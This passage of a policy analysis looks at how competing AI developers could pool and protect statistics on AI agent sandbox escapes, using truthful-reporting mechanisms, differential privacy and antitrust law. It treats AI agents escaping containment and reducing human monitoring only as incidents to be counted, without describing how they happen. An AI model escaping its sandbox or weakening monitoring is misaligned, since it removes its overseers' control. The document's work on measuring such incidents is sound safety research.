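The mechanism designed to prevent faking does worse here than an ordinary pool, even though the developers review more than twice as many logs. With its factor-of-two guarantee, it is certain to beat an ordinary pool only if there are 14 or more developers. Chen and colleagues could get as close to the joint optimum as they liked if developers had to use the pool's estimate as received, but developers can combine it with their own logs afterwards. For a pool of five, it would be much better to verify that the logs are real and then use a simple minimum.

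Like the contributors-only rule, all these rewards fail if the pool publishes its best estimate. Chen and colleagues' mechanism can also mislead a regulator who relies on the figure, because in some of its equilibria every developer adds the same constant to its data and subtracts it again from its final estimate. The developers lose nothing, but an outsider who doesn't know the constant sees the wrong rate.

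When developers' review costs differ, the group would do best if the one with the lowest costs reviewed all 224 logs, but that developer would do worse than on its own. Clinton and colleagues' mechanism leaves no developer worse off than working alone. For *m* developers, it guarantees combined errors and costs within a factor of √*m* of the best outcome that meets this condition. With five equal developers, however, working alone is also within a factor of √5, so the guarantee doesn't ensure any benefit from pooling. Clinton and colleagues also prove that for honesty to be the best choice whatever the others do, each developer's errors and costs must be at least half of what they would be alone. Any mechanism that does much better has to rely on each developer expecting the others to be honest.

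### When incidents are rare

These results measure error in absolute terms, which makes rare incidents look easy to estimate. If incidents occur independently, the variance of an estimated rate is proportional to the rate. When the rate falls to a quarter of its original value, *σ* falls by half, so self-interested developers review half as many logs and expect to find an eighth as many incidents. A safety team would probably care more about relative error. Estimating a rate to within about 20 per cent requires 25 incidents, which would take 1.25 million agent-hours to occur at E's rate and 12.5 million at A's.

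Rare incidents also make lazy reporting hard to detect. Suppose each log covers 10,000 agent-hours and the true rate is 2 escapes per million. A comparison sample of 45 logs then contains 0.9 escapes on average and has a 41 per cent chance of containing none. If it contains none, a developer that invents 45 uneventful logs matches the sample perfectly and receives the rest of the data without noise, while a developer that searches properly and finds two escapes looks suspicious.

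Differences between developers cause similar problems. E's rate of 20 is far from the others' average of 5, so Chen and colleagues' mechanism would penalize E for reporting it accurately. E could reduce the penalty by submitting data that looked more like its rivals'. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents (2025)* finds that when parties' data differ, some can free-ride while others overspend, even if nobody fakes data. Finding the cheapest way to divide the work is also computationally intractable in general.

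*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares whole distributions instead of averages. The mechanism picks a random data point from the other parties' submissions. It then uses one party's data to predict what share of the others' remaining data lies at or below that point, and penalises the party for the squared error of the prediction. If the others are honest, real data give the best prediction, and having more of it improves the prediction. The data don't need to follow a normal distribution.

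They tested this on simulated yes-or-no data, where a cheat padded its real data with invented answers. The padding always increased the cheat's penalty under the new mechanism, whereas at least one way of padding reduced it under the usual comparison of averages. This is an advantage for incident data, which are often yes-or-no answers. However, the exact guarantee requires everyone's data to come from the same distribution, and the mechanism's operator must know in advance how likely different distributions are.

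A version without that prior knowledge is only approximately truthful, and the approximation is too loose for rare incidents. With 100 logs on each side of the comparison, a developer might reduce its penalty by up to 0.005 by lying. If 1 per cent of logs contain an incident, a developer that reports none makes an error of 0.01, which adds only about 0.0001 to its squared error. That is a fiftieth of the 0.005 the theorem allows, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a developer could lower its penalty by hiding every incident.

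A more direct approach might be to pay for data. In *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025), a broker buys data from the two cheapest contributors. The cheapest collects almost all of it, and the other collects a single data point that the broker uses as a check, because a sole contributor could invent all its data without being caught. This scheme could work for testing attacks on an openly available model, but not for measuring escapes at five companies, since the cheapest developer can't search its rivals' logs. With yes-or-no data and a 1 per cent incident rate, the single check would also show no incident 99 times out of 100.

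In *Incentivizing Data Collaboration*, a party receives the pooled estimate only if the reported quality of its data passes a threshold set for that party, and it pays more when the others' data are more relevant to it. Each party then has more reason to improve its data when the others improve theirs. Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, study rewards and penalties for yes-or-no reports that nobody can check. They compare reporting a real observation with reporting whatever seemed likely beforehand. In some cases, no ratio of rewards to penalties makes parties willing both to join and to report what they observed. This problem is likely to arise with rare incidents, because "no incident" is usually a good guess.

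Requiring a minimum number of real logs avoids these statistical problems, since the reward doesn't depend on what the logs contain. But a developer can submit genuine logs that its staff have barely read. An outsider could also use staged escapes, suggested earlier for estimating detection rates, to decide who gets the result. Suppose the outsider hides 40 in each developer's logs, and a developer must find at least 20 to receive the pooled result. A developer that catches three-quarters of escapes would almost always pass, while one that catches a quarter would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. The outsider would need access to the logs, which some developers might refuse.

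## Choosing a statistic that lying cannot exploit

A developer that knows its true incident rate can still submit a false one. With some statistics, it can then work out the true result from the announced one, but with others it risks misleading itself as well as its competitors.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, worked out how to tell these cases apart. In their model, each party sends an input to a trusted centre, which applies a function known to everyone and announces the result. A party's strategy consists of a declaration function, which determines what it tells the centre given its true input, and an interpretation function, which determines what it concludes from the announcement and its true input. An honest party declares the truth and accepts the announced result.

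Every party's first priority is to learn the correct answer, and its second is to be the only one that does. Shoham and Tennenholtz compare this to biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each wants to publish the whole sequence, but would rather be the sole author. The first priority always outweighs the second, so a party won't accept any risk of a wrong answer in order to mislead the others.

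A function is NCC only if honesty is an equilibrium among such parties, so any lie must either never change the result or, for some combination of the others' inputs, leave the liar with the wrong answer. McGrew and colleagues note that longer exchanges of messages with the centre would not make any more functions computable. Halpern and Teague showed that parties can also compute NCC functions without a centre.

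### When a liar can recover the answer

For yes-or-no functions, Shoham and Tennenholtz give an exact test, and the proof is short. After lying, a party hears either yes or no, and it can accept the answer, reverse it, always conclude yes, or always conclude no.

A party that has lied about its input is always right to accept the answer only if its input never matters, in which case the lie misleads nobody. It is always right to reverse the answer only if changing its input always changes the result, which makes the function reversible. It is always right to draw a fixed conclusion only if its true input settles the result by itself. If the opposite input would have left the result open, the function is dominated. When a function is neither reversible nor dominated, a party therefore cannot mislead the others and still be sure of getting the right result itself.

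Suppose the five developers test whether their sandboxes withstand a new attack, and B's fails. As with the earlier questions about rates above 5, B can safely claim that its sandbox held if the centre announces whether an odd number held (the parity function, which is reversible) or whether all five held (the AND function, which is dominated). If the centre announces whether most held (the majority function), B can't safely lie, because it can't tell whether a "yes" is true or the result of its own lie.

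How much this deters B depends on the strict ranking. If every sandbox has an even chance of holding, B's lie misleads its rivals 6 times in 16, and B's own best guess is wrong 5 times in 16. A developer that weighed the two outcomes against each other would therefore lie if misleading its rivals were worth more than five-sixths as much as getting the right answer. That seems unlikely for a question about sandbox security, but it could happen between close competitors.

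The test also considers only one liar at a time. *Data Curation from Privacy-Aware Agents* (2022) mentions later work by Ashlagi, Klinger and Tennenholtz on groups that deviate together. In the majority example, three developers whose sandboxes all failed would know the answer if they shared their results, so they could lie together without risk.

### The same lie with a mean and a median

The true rates are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, with a mean of 8. If E enters 5 instead of 20, the total falls from 40 to 25 and the centre announces a mean of 5. E knows that it left out 15, so it adds 15/5 = 3 and gets the true mean of 8, while the others believe the mean is 5.

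*Models for Privacy-Preserving Collaboration* (Jiang, 2007) gives the formula for two parties. The liar adds to the computed mean half the difference between its true input and the one it entered. With *n* parties, it adds 1/*n* of the difference. This works whatever the others entered, so the mean is reversible in the broader sense that a liar can undo its own lie.

Adding random noise to the result wouldn't remove E's advantage from lying, as *Long-term Data Sharing under Exclusivity Attacks* (Gafni and Tennenholtz, 2022) explains for a sum. E can correct for its own lie, which leaves it with the same noise as if it had been honest, while its rivals are left with both the noise and the error from the lie.

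Now suppose the centre announces the median, whose true value is 6. If E enters 5, the inputs become 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the centre again announces 5. E's true rate is above all the others, so the true median is the third-lowest of its rivals' rates. E can infer from the announcement only that this rate is at least 5, so it could be 6, 9 or 15, for example.

The median of five is the developer's own input if that lies between the second-lowest and third-lowest of its rivals' rates, here 4 and 6. Otherwise, it is whichever of those two rates is closer to the input. E can enter anything from 6 upwards without changing the result. To mislead anyone, it has to enter less than 6, and then it no longer learns its rivals' third-lowest rate.

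The same reasoning applies to other statistics:

| Statistic | True result | Lie | Announced result | Can the liar recover the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | E enters 5 | 5 | Yes, by adding 3 |
| Median | 6 | E enters 5 | 5 | No |
| Number of rates above 5 | 3 | E enters 5 | 2 | Yes, by adding 1 |
| Whether at least three are above 5 | Yes | E enters 5 | No | No |
| Highest rate | 20 | E enters 5 | 8 | Yes, because its own 20 is higher |
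| Second-highest rate | 8 | E enters 5 | 6 | No |
| Lowest rate | 2 | A enters 30 | 4 | Yes, because its own 2 is lower |

Shoham and Tennenholtz state, without proof, that when inputs are independent, every ranked position except the highest and lowest is NCC. A count is a sum of ones and zeros, so it has the same weakness as the mean. Computing only whether the count reaches a threshold removes that weakness, provided no developer can settle the answer alone. The maximum is less exposed than the mean. Gafni and Tennenholtz show that no strategy can both mislead others about the maximum every time and always let the liar work out the truth. Here, only E can safely mislead its rivals by entering a lower rate, because E has the highest rate.

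The median's protection is weaker in practice than the table suggests. After lying, E still knows that the true median is at least 5, while its rivals don't. If E guessed 7, its error would be 1, the same as theirs. E may also care more about the published figure than about knowing the truth. Entering 0 would lower the median from 6 to 4. The mean would fall further, from 8 to 4, but even with the median, customers would see a better figure than the true one.

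The median also doesn't reflect how bad the worst developer is. If E's rate rose from 20 to 200, the mean would rise from 8 to 44 but the median would stay at 6. A regulator that wanted to know how often agents escape couldn't use the median, but a developer could use it to compare itself with a typical rival, and might even prefer it to a mean that one company can dominate. The second-highest rate would show more about poor performers, though not about the very worst. How much each statistic reveals about the individual inputs is a separate question.

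### Paying for honesty

The centre could also pay the parties, or occasionally announce a wrong answer on purpose. Shoham and Tennenholtz found that the value of these extra powers depends on whether inputs are correlated, meaning that a party's own input tells it something about the others'. Their results for yes-or-no functions are:

| Inputs | Centre only announces the result | Centre may deliberately err, with a small probability | Centre can make payments that are small on average |
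|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | NCC if neither reversible nor dominated | NCC if neither reversible nor dominated | NCC if not reversible |
| Correlated | NCC if neither reversible nor dominated | NCC if not dominated | Always NCC |

Payments deal with dominated functions fairly easily. If the question is whether all five sandboxes held, the centre can pay a small sum to any developer that admits a failure. B's sandbox failed, so B already knows the answer and has nothing to lose by being honest. A developer whose sandbox held might claim a failure for the money, but it would then always hear "no". If each of the other four sandboxes has an even chance of holding, that answer would be wrong one time in 16, so a payment below a sixteenth of what the right answer is worth to the developer would not justify the lie. Shoham and Tennenholtz state that payments can also make the highest and lowest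 rates computable.

Payments can't prevent lying about the inputs to a reversible function when those inputs are independent. A liar always recovers the right answer, so it cares only about the money and about misleading its rivals. It can't use its true input to predict what the others will enter, so a given declaration has the same expected payment whether it is true or false. If one declaration pays more, every developer will make it regardless of its true input. If both pay the same, the payments don't deter lying.

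Correlation lets the centre offer a bet that is good for an honest developer and bad for a liar. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of developers have rates above 5, and a correct answer is worth 1 to each developer. A developer whose rate is at or below 5 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that all four rivals' rates are too. A developer whose rate is above 5 thinks that chance is 10 per cent. A developer that declares a rate above 5 gets nothing. One that declares a rate at or below 5 receives 1.01 if all four rivals declare the same, and otherwise pays 0.42.

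An honest developer at or below 5 can expect about

0.3 × 1.01 − 0.7 × 0.42 = 0.01.

A developer above 5 that makes the same declaration can expect

0.1 × 1.01 − 0.9 × 0.42 = −0.28.

Both now do best by telling the truth. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that a bet of this kind exists for every yes-or-no function whenever inputs are correlated, even weakly. The expected payment can be as small as the centre likes, but in their construction the actual payments are about as large as the value of the answer. The centre could scale down the bet for developers with a strict ranking, because any expected loss would deter them from a lie whose only benefit is misleading rivals. If a developer would pay to mislead its rivals, the expected loss from lying has to exceed the amount it would pay.

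The designer also has to choose which lie to deter more strongly. In this example, a developer at or below 5 loses only 0.01 by claiming to be above it. Deterring this lie only weakly is probably right for incident rates, since developers have more reason to hide a bad record than a good one.

When inputs are correlated, the centre can reward developers with accuracy instead of money. It gives a developer the right answer slightly more often if that developer's declaration fits with the others'. This can't work for a dominated function, because a developer that already knows the answer doesn't care what the centre tells it. The centre must also announce answers privately, since developers could ignore a wrong answer if the correct one were public.

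### Are incident rates correlated enough?

Developers' incident rates are probably somewhat correlated, because companies train their models in similar ways and a new method of escaping one sandbox may work on several. But the bet depends on what a developer's own rate adds to public knowledge. If everyone already knows that a new attack has made escapes more common, the centre can't use that shared increase to detect lies. The remaining private information may mostly reflect differences in containment and monitoring, which could be nearly independent across developers.

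When correlation is weak, the bet needs larger stakes to deter lying. If the two probabilities in the example were 7 and 6 per cent instead of 30 and 10, a liar would expect to lose only about a hundredth of the amount at stake. The centre would need stakes about 27 times as large to deter lying as strongly as in the original example.

The centre would also need to know these probabilities, and the developers would have to agree with its figures. Estimating a 30 per cent probability from 20 annual pools would leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points, half the gap between 30 and 10 per cent. After 20 years, changes in the technology would have made the early data irrelevant. The theorem's conclusion that every yes-or-no function becomes computable is therefore of little use to a new pool of five developers. The theorem also doesn't cover the mean, which isn't a yes-or-no function.

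### Averages with a hidden number of data points

Kantarcioglu and Jiang (2013), in *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis*, extended the theory to data analysis among competitors. They looked for analyses in which telling the truth is every party's best choice. According to Gafni and Tennenholtz, they found that whether an average meets this condition depends on whether the parties know the total number of data points.

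This distinction matters for the pooled incident rate, in which each agent-hour is in effect a data point. Suppose E had 20 escapes in a million hours but enters 5, and the centre announces a rate of 5 per million. To get the true rate, E should add 15/5 = 3 if the pool covers 5 million hours, but only 15/10 = 1.5 if it covers 10 million. As long as the centre keeps the total hours secret, E can't be sure how much to add.

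In practice, E could probably estimate the pool's total hours. Suppose E knows from market research that the pool covers between 4.5 and 5.5 million hours. It can then place the true rate between 7.7 and 8.3, while its rivals believe the rate is 5. Under a strict ranking, even this small uncertainty would deter E from lying, but a real company might well accept it.

A pool that updates whenever someone adds data would be worse, because Gafni and Tennenholtz show that a firm can use two submissions to discover the hidden total. Suppose E's four rivals have entered 20 escapes in 4 million hours. E enters a million hours with no escapes, and the centre announces 20/5 = 4 escapes per million hours. E then enters another million with no escapes, and the centre announces 20/6 = 3.33. Only one combination of rivals' escapes and hours fits both figures, so E can work out that the true rate is 8,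 while its rivals have only the 3.33.

A firm could also withhold some of its data when it can infer the true result, then enter the rest later so that future results are correct. A late batch of incident reports would look ordinary. Gafni and Tennenholtz point out that firms may be more willing to omit data than to invent it, because they can blame an omission on data cleaning or an operational problem.

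Gafni and Tennenholtz also analyse a pool that collects data in fixed rounds and announces one result per round. They prove that this stops such attacks on linear regression, and the proof extends to other results that minimise a total error over data points, including an average. However, the proof relies on the possibility that a rival has entered a very large amount of data, which a developer with a good estimate of its rivals' hours can largely rule out. Fixed rounds are still worth having because they add almost no burden and remove the easiest way to discover the total.

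### Taxes that make an average truthful

*Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (Teranishi, Kogiso and Tanaka, 2025) describes an encrypted protocol in which selfish parties truthfully compute an average. This does not conflict with the result for the mean, because the parties in this model have a different goal. Each wants the average to be close to its own number, as a robot might want a group to meet near its own starting point. Each party therefore tries to minimize the squared distance between the average and its own number, plus a tax.

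The tax equals the sum of everyone else's squared distances. Each party therefore bears the group's total, which the true average minimises. The tax resembles the fees of Clarke and Groves, which also make each person account for their effect on others.

In a simulation, five parties started with the values 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. When the second party refused to move from 2, its distance cost fell from 1.85 to 0, but its tax rose from 8.80 to 14.43. Its total cost rose from 10.65 to 14.43, so it had no reason to cheat.

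This tax would backfire among developers who mainly want to know the true incident rate. If E honestly enters 20, the mean is 8 and E pays 36 + 16 + 4 + 0 = 56, the sum of the other four entries' squared distances from the mean. If E enters 5, the mean falls to 5 and E's tax falls to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. E can still work out the true mean of 8, so it saves 36 in tax by misleading its rivals and still learns the true rate.

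Teranishi and colleagues' guarantee of honesty is only approximate, even for parties with the intended preferences. The protocol approaches the average through repeated exchanges, and the most a party could gain by cheating shrinks towards zero as the number of exchanges grows. The protocol also needs an outside supervisor that hands out random numbers, checks the tax payments and doesn't collude with any party. The taxes don't sum to zero, and in the incident-rate example honest developers would pay a total of 800. Teranishi and colleagues also acknowledge that parties may prefer not to take part.

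### Averages of inputs that nobody can alter

Brânzei and colleagues' average mechanism needs no taxes because it assumes all-or-nothing inputs, which a developer can submit truthfully or withhold but can't alter. A developer that lied could undo the effect of its lie on the mean, but this assumption rules out lying. Brânzei and colleagues note that if parties could lie freely, each would do best to reveal nothing useful and combine the output with its own data afterwards, and the exchange would collapse.

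The results for averages therefore fit together once their assumptions are side by side:

| Source | What each party wants | What it can enter | When an average works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantarcioglu and Jiang | To know the average, and then to keep it from others | Any data | When it can't work out the total number of data points |
| Teranishi and colleagues | An average close to its own number, and a low tax | Any number | With taxes and a supervisor, approximately |
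| Brânzei and colleagues | To learn more than its best-informed rival | Its true number or nothing | When only contributors receive the result |

The third set of assumptions fits a pool of AI developers best, but only if someone outside the developers can verify their inputs. Otherwise, a median or a threshold question would be safer than a mean, though a safety team would learn less about the worst records.

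## Limiting what the result reveals

MPC hides everything except the result, but with only five developers the result reveals a lot. C entered 6 and sees a mean of 8, so it knows that the other four rates add up to 34. If C can guess from public statements that A, B and D have rates of 2, 4 and 8, give or take 2 each, it can place E's rate between 14 and 26. Four colluding developers can work out the fifth's rate exactly, as the secret-sharing example showed. If only A, B and C colluded, they would know that D's and E's rates add up to 28, so at least one of those rates is 14 or more.

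Outsiders can make similar calculations when a pool publishes more than one result. Suppose A to D publish a mean of 5 one year, and E joins the next year, when the mean is 8. If the other four rates haven't changed, E's rate is 5 × 8 − 4 × 5 = 20. If their total could have moved by 3 in either direction, E's rate is between 17 and 23. Statisticians call this a differencing attack. It also works within a single report, such as one that gives a mean for all five developers and another for the four based in the United States. The safest rule is to fix the groups in advance and never publish figures for two groups that differ by only one member.

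Publishing several statistics about the same group has a similar effect. Suppose the pool announces a mean rate of 8, a median of 6, a highest rate of 20 and a lowest of 2. The five rates total 40, so B can subtract the median, highest and lowest to get 12. Its own rate is 4, so the remaining rate must be 8. B now has all five rates and only has to guess which rate belongs to which rival.

A median is harder than a mean to exploit by lying, but with five developers it is always one developer's exact rate. If the median is 6 and A, B, D and E collude, they can see that none of them entered 6, so C must have. If A, B, C and D collude against E, they learn only that E's rate is at least 6. The median gives more protection to the best and worst performers than to the one in the middle, which is useful because the worst performer usually has the most to hide.

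### What differential privacy would cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one contributor. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The pool adds random noise to its result, and a parameter, *ε*, sets the strength of the protection. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of inputs that differ only in one developer's entry. For every set of possible results *S*, the procedure *M* must satisfy

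Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) is in *S*].

When *ε* is 1, changing one developer's entry can make any given result at most 2.72 times as likely. If developers A to D share their rates with one another and think E's rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20, they can be at most 73 per cent confident of either value after seeing the noisy mean.

The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the most that one developer could change the result, divided by *ε*. If rates can be anything from 0 to 50, one developer can move the mean of five by 50/5 = 10, so the scale is 10 when *ε* = 1. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 14, while the true mean is only 8. The published figure would be within 2 of the true mean 18 per cent of the time and below zero 22 per cent of the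 time.

Every developer would get a better estimate of the mean by assuming that its own rate was typical than by using this figure. E's rate is the furthest from the mean, with a squared error of 144, but the noise in the figure has an average squared error of 200.

There are several ways to reduce the noise, but none works well for five developers:

- **More contributors.** With 101 contributors, as in Boston's 2025 study, the standard deviation would be only 0.7. There aren't nearly that many frontier AI developers.
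- **Weaker protection.** Reducing the standard deviation to 1 would require an *ε* of about 14, which allows one developer's entry to make a result more than a million times as likely. That is hardly any protection.
- **A lower cap.** If developers entered any rate above 10 as 10, the standard deviation would fall to 2.8. But E's rate would count as 10, lowering the mean to 6 before any noise. The developers would also have to choose the cap without looking at the data.

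Repeating the computation weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of *ε* accumulate. Five annual releases with an *ε* of 1 each add up to a total *ε* of 5. To keep the total at 1, each release would need noise with a standard deviation of 71.

No developer must know the noise, because a developer that did could subtract it from the result. The protocol can generate the noise from random numbers that all five developers contribute, so nobody knows it unless all five collude. If each developer instead added enough noise to its own input to protect itself, the standard deviation of the mean would rise from 14 to 32.

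Protecting individual incidents takes much less noise than protecting a whole developer. Each developer ran its agents for a million hours, so adding or removing one incident changes the mean rate by only 0.2. With an *ε* of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.28, a fiftieth of what it was for a whole developer. Protecting a user who could be involved in up to three incidents would require a standard deviation of 0.85. A mean of 8 would still be useful with either amount of noise.

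This weaker version could reassure customers who worry that an incident in the logs might identify them. It would barely protect E, because the other four could still estimate its rate with a standard error of only 1.4. Anyone judging a scheme that promises differential privacy should therefore ask whether it protects developers, users or incidents.

### Bands, minimum sizes and delays

A simpler approach is to announce only a range. If the pool announces that the mean is at least 5 and below 10, A to D can conclude only that E's rate is at least 5 and below 30. E's safety team still learns that its rate is more than twice the average. But C, with a rate of 6, can't tell whether it is above or below average, and nobody would notice if the mean fell from 8 to 5.5 the next year.

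Reporting a band instead of the exact mean gives no general guarantee of privacy. The other four developers could choose false inputs to test a guess about E's rate. If their entries added up to 10 instead of 20, the mean would reach 5 only if E's rate was at least 15. They could learn one such fact each time the pool ran.

A minimum group size, such as Boston's eight companies, prevents releases about very small groups but doesn't stop differencing between larger ones. If eight developers have a mean rate of 7 and the mean rises to 9 when a ninth joins, the ninth developer's rate must be (9 × 9) − (8 × 7) = 25. A minimum size also doesn't protect a contributor if all the others collude. Some statistical agencies withhold a figure when one contributor accounts for too much of it, and a pooled figure that includes E would fail many such tests because E has half of the escapes.

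Delaying the release by a year would not stop a rival from working out E's rate, but the rival would have less use for it by then, especially if E had fixed the problem. Safety teams would also get the average late. If every developer's rate halved in the meantime, the published mean would be 8 when the current mean was 4. A developer with a current rate of 6 might then think it was doing better than average when it was doing worse.

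| What the pool releases | What A to D can learn about E by colluding | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mean | Its rate is 20 | None |
| Exact median | Its rate is at least 6 | Says little about the worst records |
| Mean as a band from 5 to 10 | Its rate is at least 5 and below 30 | Hides small differences and changes |
| Mean with noise protecting whole developers, *ε* = 1 | Very little | The figure is useless for five developers |
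| Mean with noise protecting incidents, *ε* = 1 | Its rate is about 20, give or take 1.4 | Very small |
| Exact mean, a year late | Its rate was 20 a year ago | The figure may be out of date |
| Nothing, because the group is too small | Nothing | No statistic |

For five developers, a band or a median is probably the best compromise. A developer that worries mainly about outsiders could accept the exact mean, as long as the pool avoids differencing.

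### How competition law treats pooled data

Competitors that exchange information may also break competition law (antitrust law in the United States). The main concern is that companies can compete less, without agreeing to, when they know one another's prices or plans.

American courts usually judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, meaning they examine its actual effects on competition. Price-fixing agreements are illegal whatever their effects. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and summaries of past sales. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court let a lawsuit proceed against oil companies that had exchanged salary data. The court considered how recent and specific the data were and whether they were public.

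The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors use similar criteria. Exchanging commercially sensitive information can be illegal by itself if it reduces uncertainty about how rivals will behave, and one exchange can be enough. Aggregated data is much less of a concern under the guidelines if individual companies' figures are hard to identify. The exact mean of the five developers' rates might therefore cause more difficulty than a band, since four of them could work out the fifth's rate by pooling their own.

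MPC does not make an illegal exchange legal. The Department of Justice (DOJ) has applied ordinary antitrust rules to companies that coordinate through shared software, in its case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. According to the summary in Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a DOJ official advised companies to know what data go into pricing tools and where the outputs go. A pool that computed a recommended price would be suspect however well it hid the inputs.

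### The safe harbours that US agencies withdrew

The DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to publish conditions under which they would normally not challenge an exchange of information. The most relevant ones came from their 1996 statements on health care. To qualify, a survey had to be run by a third party and use data more than three months old from at least five providers, with no provider accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. The results also had to be aggregated enough to conceal individual providers' figures. The statements applied only to health care, but companies in other industries used them as a guide. The agencies withdrew them in 2023. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the agencies have also withdrawn their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

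The FTC and the DOJ's 2000 guidelines included a safe harbour for companies with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent. According to the law-firm alert *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they no longer considered them reliable for modern markets. In February 2026, they asked for comments on possible replacements, including guidance on information and data sharing. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants them to restore the safe harbour, but it would be unlikely to help the leading AI developers, since five of them together would almost certainly exceed the 20 per cent limit.

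Cybersecurity offers a more encouraging precedent. In 2014, the two agencies stated that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the agencies thought exchanging technical threat information was unlikely to cause problems. Congress added a legal exemption in 2015. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that AI needs the same treatment, because agency guidance alone can't protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law. Its authors helped develop a legislative proposal, and their organisation supports the resulting bill.

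The article also reports testimony from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. This is good evidence that companies' lawyers are cautious, but it doesn't show that an exemption would lead to much more sharing. The article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also hold companies back.

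### Proposals for an AI exemption

The bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced in July. It would let companies exchange information about a list of AI security risks, as long as they act in good faith and solely to address those risks. One of the listed risks is an AI system that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or contain it. The bill would probably cover a count of serious sandbox escapes, but it might not cover a count that included trivial ones.

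Several conditions would affect the design of a pool:

- A company receiving information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. A developer that advertised its escape rate as a quarter of the industry average could therefore lose the exemption.
- In court, the companies would have to prove that they met the good-faith and exclusive-purpose tests.
- The exemption for exchanging information would not cover price or cost data.
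- Companies that agreed to delay or limit AI development would have to notify the DOJ first. This would matter for a pool that helped enforce a perplexity limit.

Senators also tried to put an antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow one earlier in the year. A similar amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, used much of the same wording.

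The politics became harder in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals slow AI development together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both an exemption and new regulations. By October, the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

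AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports on a private lawsuit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown. Computing a safety statistic together is very different from agreeing to slow down, but the lawsuit shows that developers have to consider private plaintiffs as well as the government. If a pool began just before several companies delayed their models, it could become evidence in such a case.

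Officials have not ruled out safety cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them. According to the headline, the EU's antitrust chief said competition reduces risk, which suggests little enthusiasm for relaxing the rules.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who considered coordinated slowdowns opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another said courts may not be able to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding. Developers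 would therefore be wise to argue that their statistic doesn't harm competition, rather than that its safety benefits outweigh the harm.

### Lowering the legal risk

A pooled incident rate has several advantages under these rules, provided its designers keep it narrow:

| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Past sandbox escapes | Prices, costs, customers or release plans |
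| Detail | One band or average for the whole group | Figures that identify individual developers |
| Timing | Yearly, using data at least three months old | Frequent releases of current data |
| Access | Public, or open to any developer on fair terms | Only a few large companies |
| Use | Improving containment | Agreeing to slow or limit development |

Even a narrow safety statistic could weaken competition if companies compete on safety. Company A, with a rate of 2, might see that the mean is 8 and decide to spend less on containment. This risk is probably small, since escapes are damaging in themselves, but lawyers for the pool should expect the argument. Pooling pretraining loss is riskier because loss measures capability, and the companies compete directly on that.

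The access row conflicts with the earlier advice to give results only to contributors, because a private exchange among the largest companies looks worse to a competition authority than a public report. Publishing the result a year later, also suggested earlier, would ease the conflict. Smaller developers should also be able to join the pool on the same terms.

MPC helps because no employee needs to see a rival's figures or discuss them at a meeting. The developers should keep a record of the exact program they ran, so they can later show what it computed and released. An outside organisation could run the pool and keep conversations between competitors to a minimum.

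Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, they can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow for urgent security work. The delay matters much less for an annual statistic, since the developers could request a letter while still agreeing on what counts as an escape. The letter would not stop a private lawsuit.

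## Checking the inputs

A developer that submits a false number to a pooled mean can correct the result for its own lie, while the others are left with a wrong figure. A pool that computes a mean therefore needs inputs that a developer can withhold but not alter. Cryptography can tie an input to a log that the developer can no longer change, but it can't show that the log is complete. Checking that it is complete requires an outsider with access to the company and some penalty for cheating.

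### Tying an input to a log

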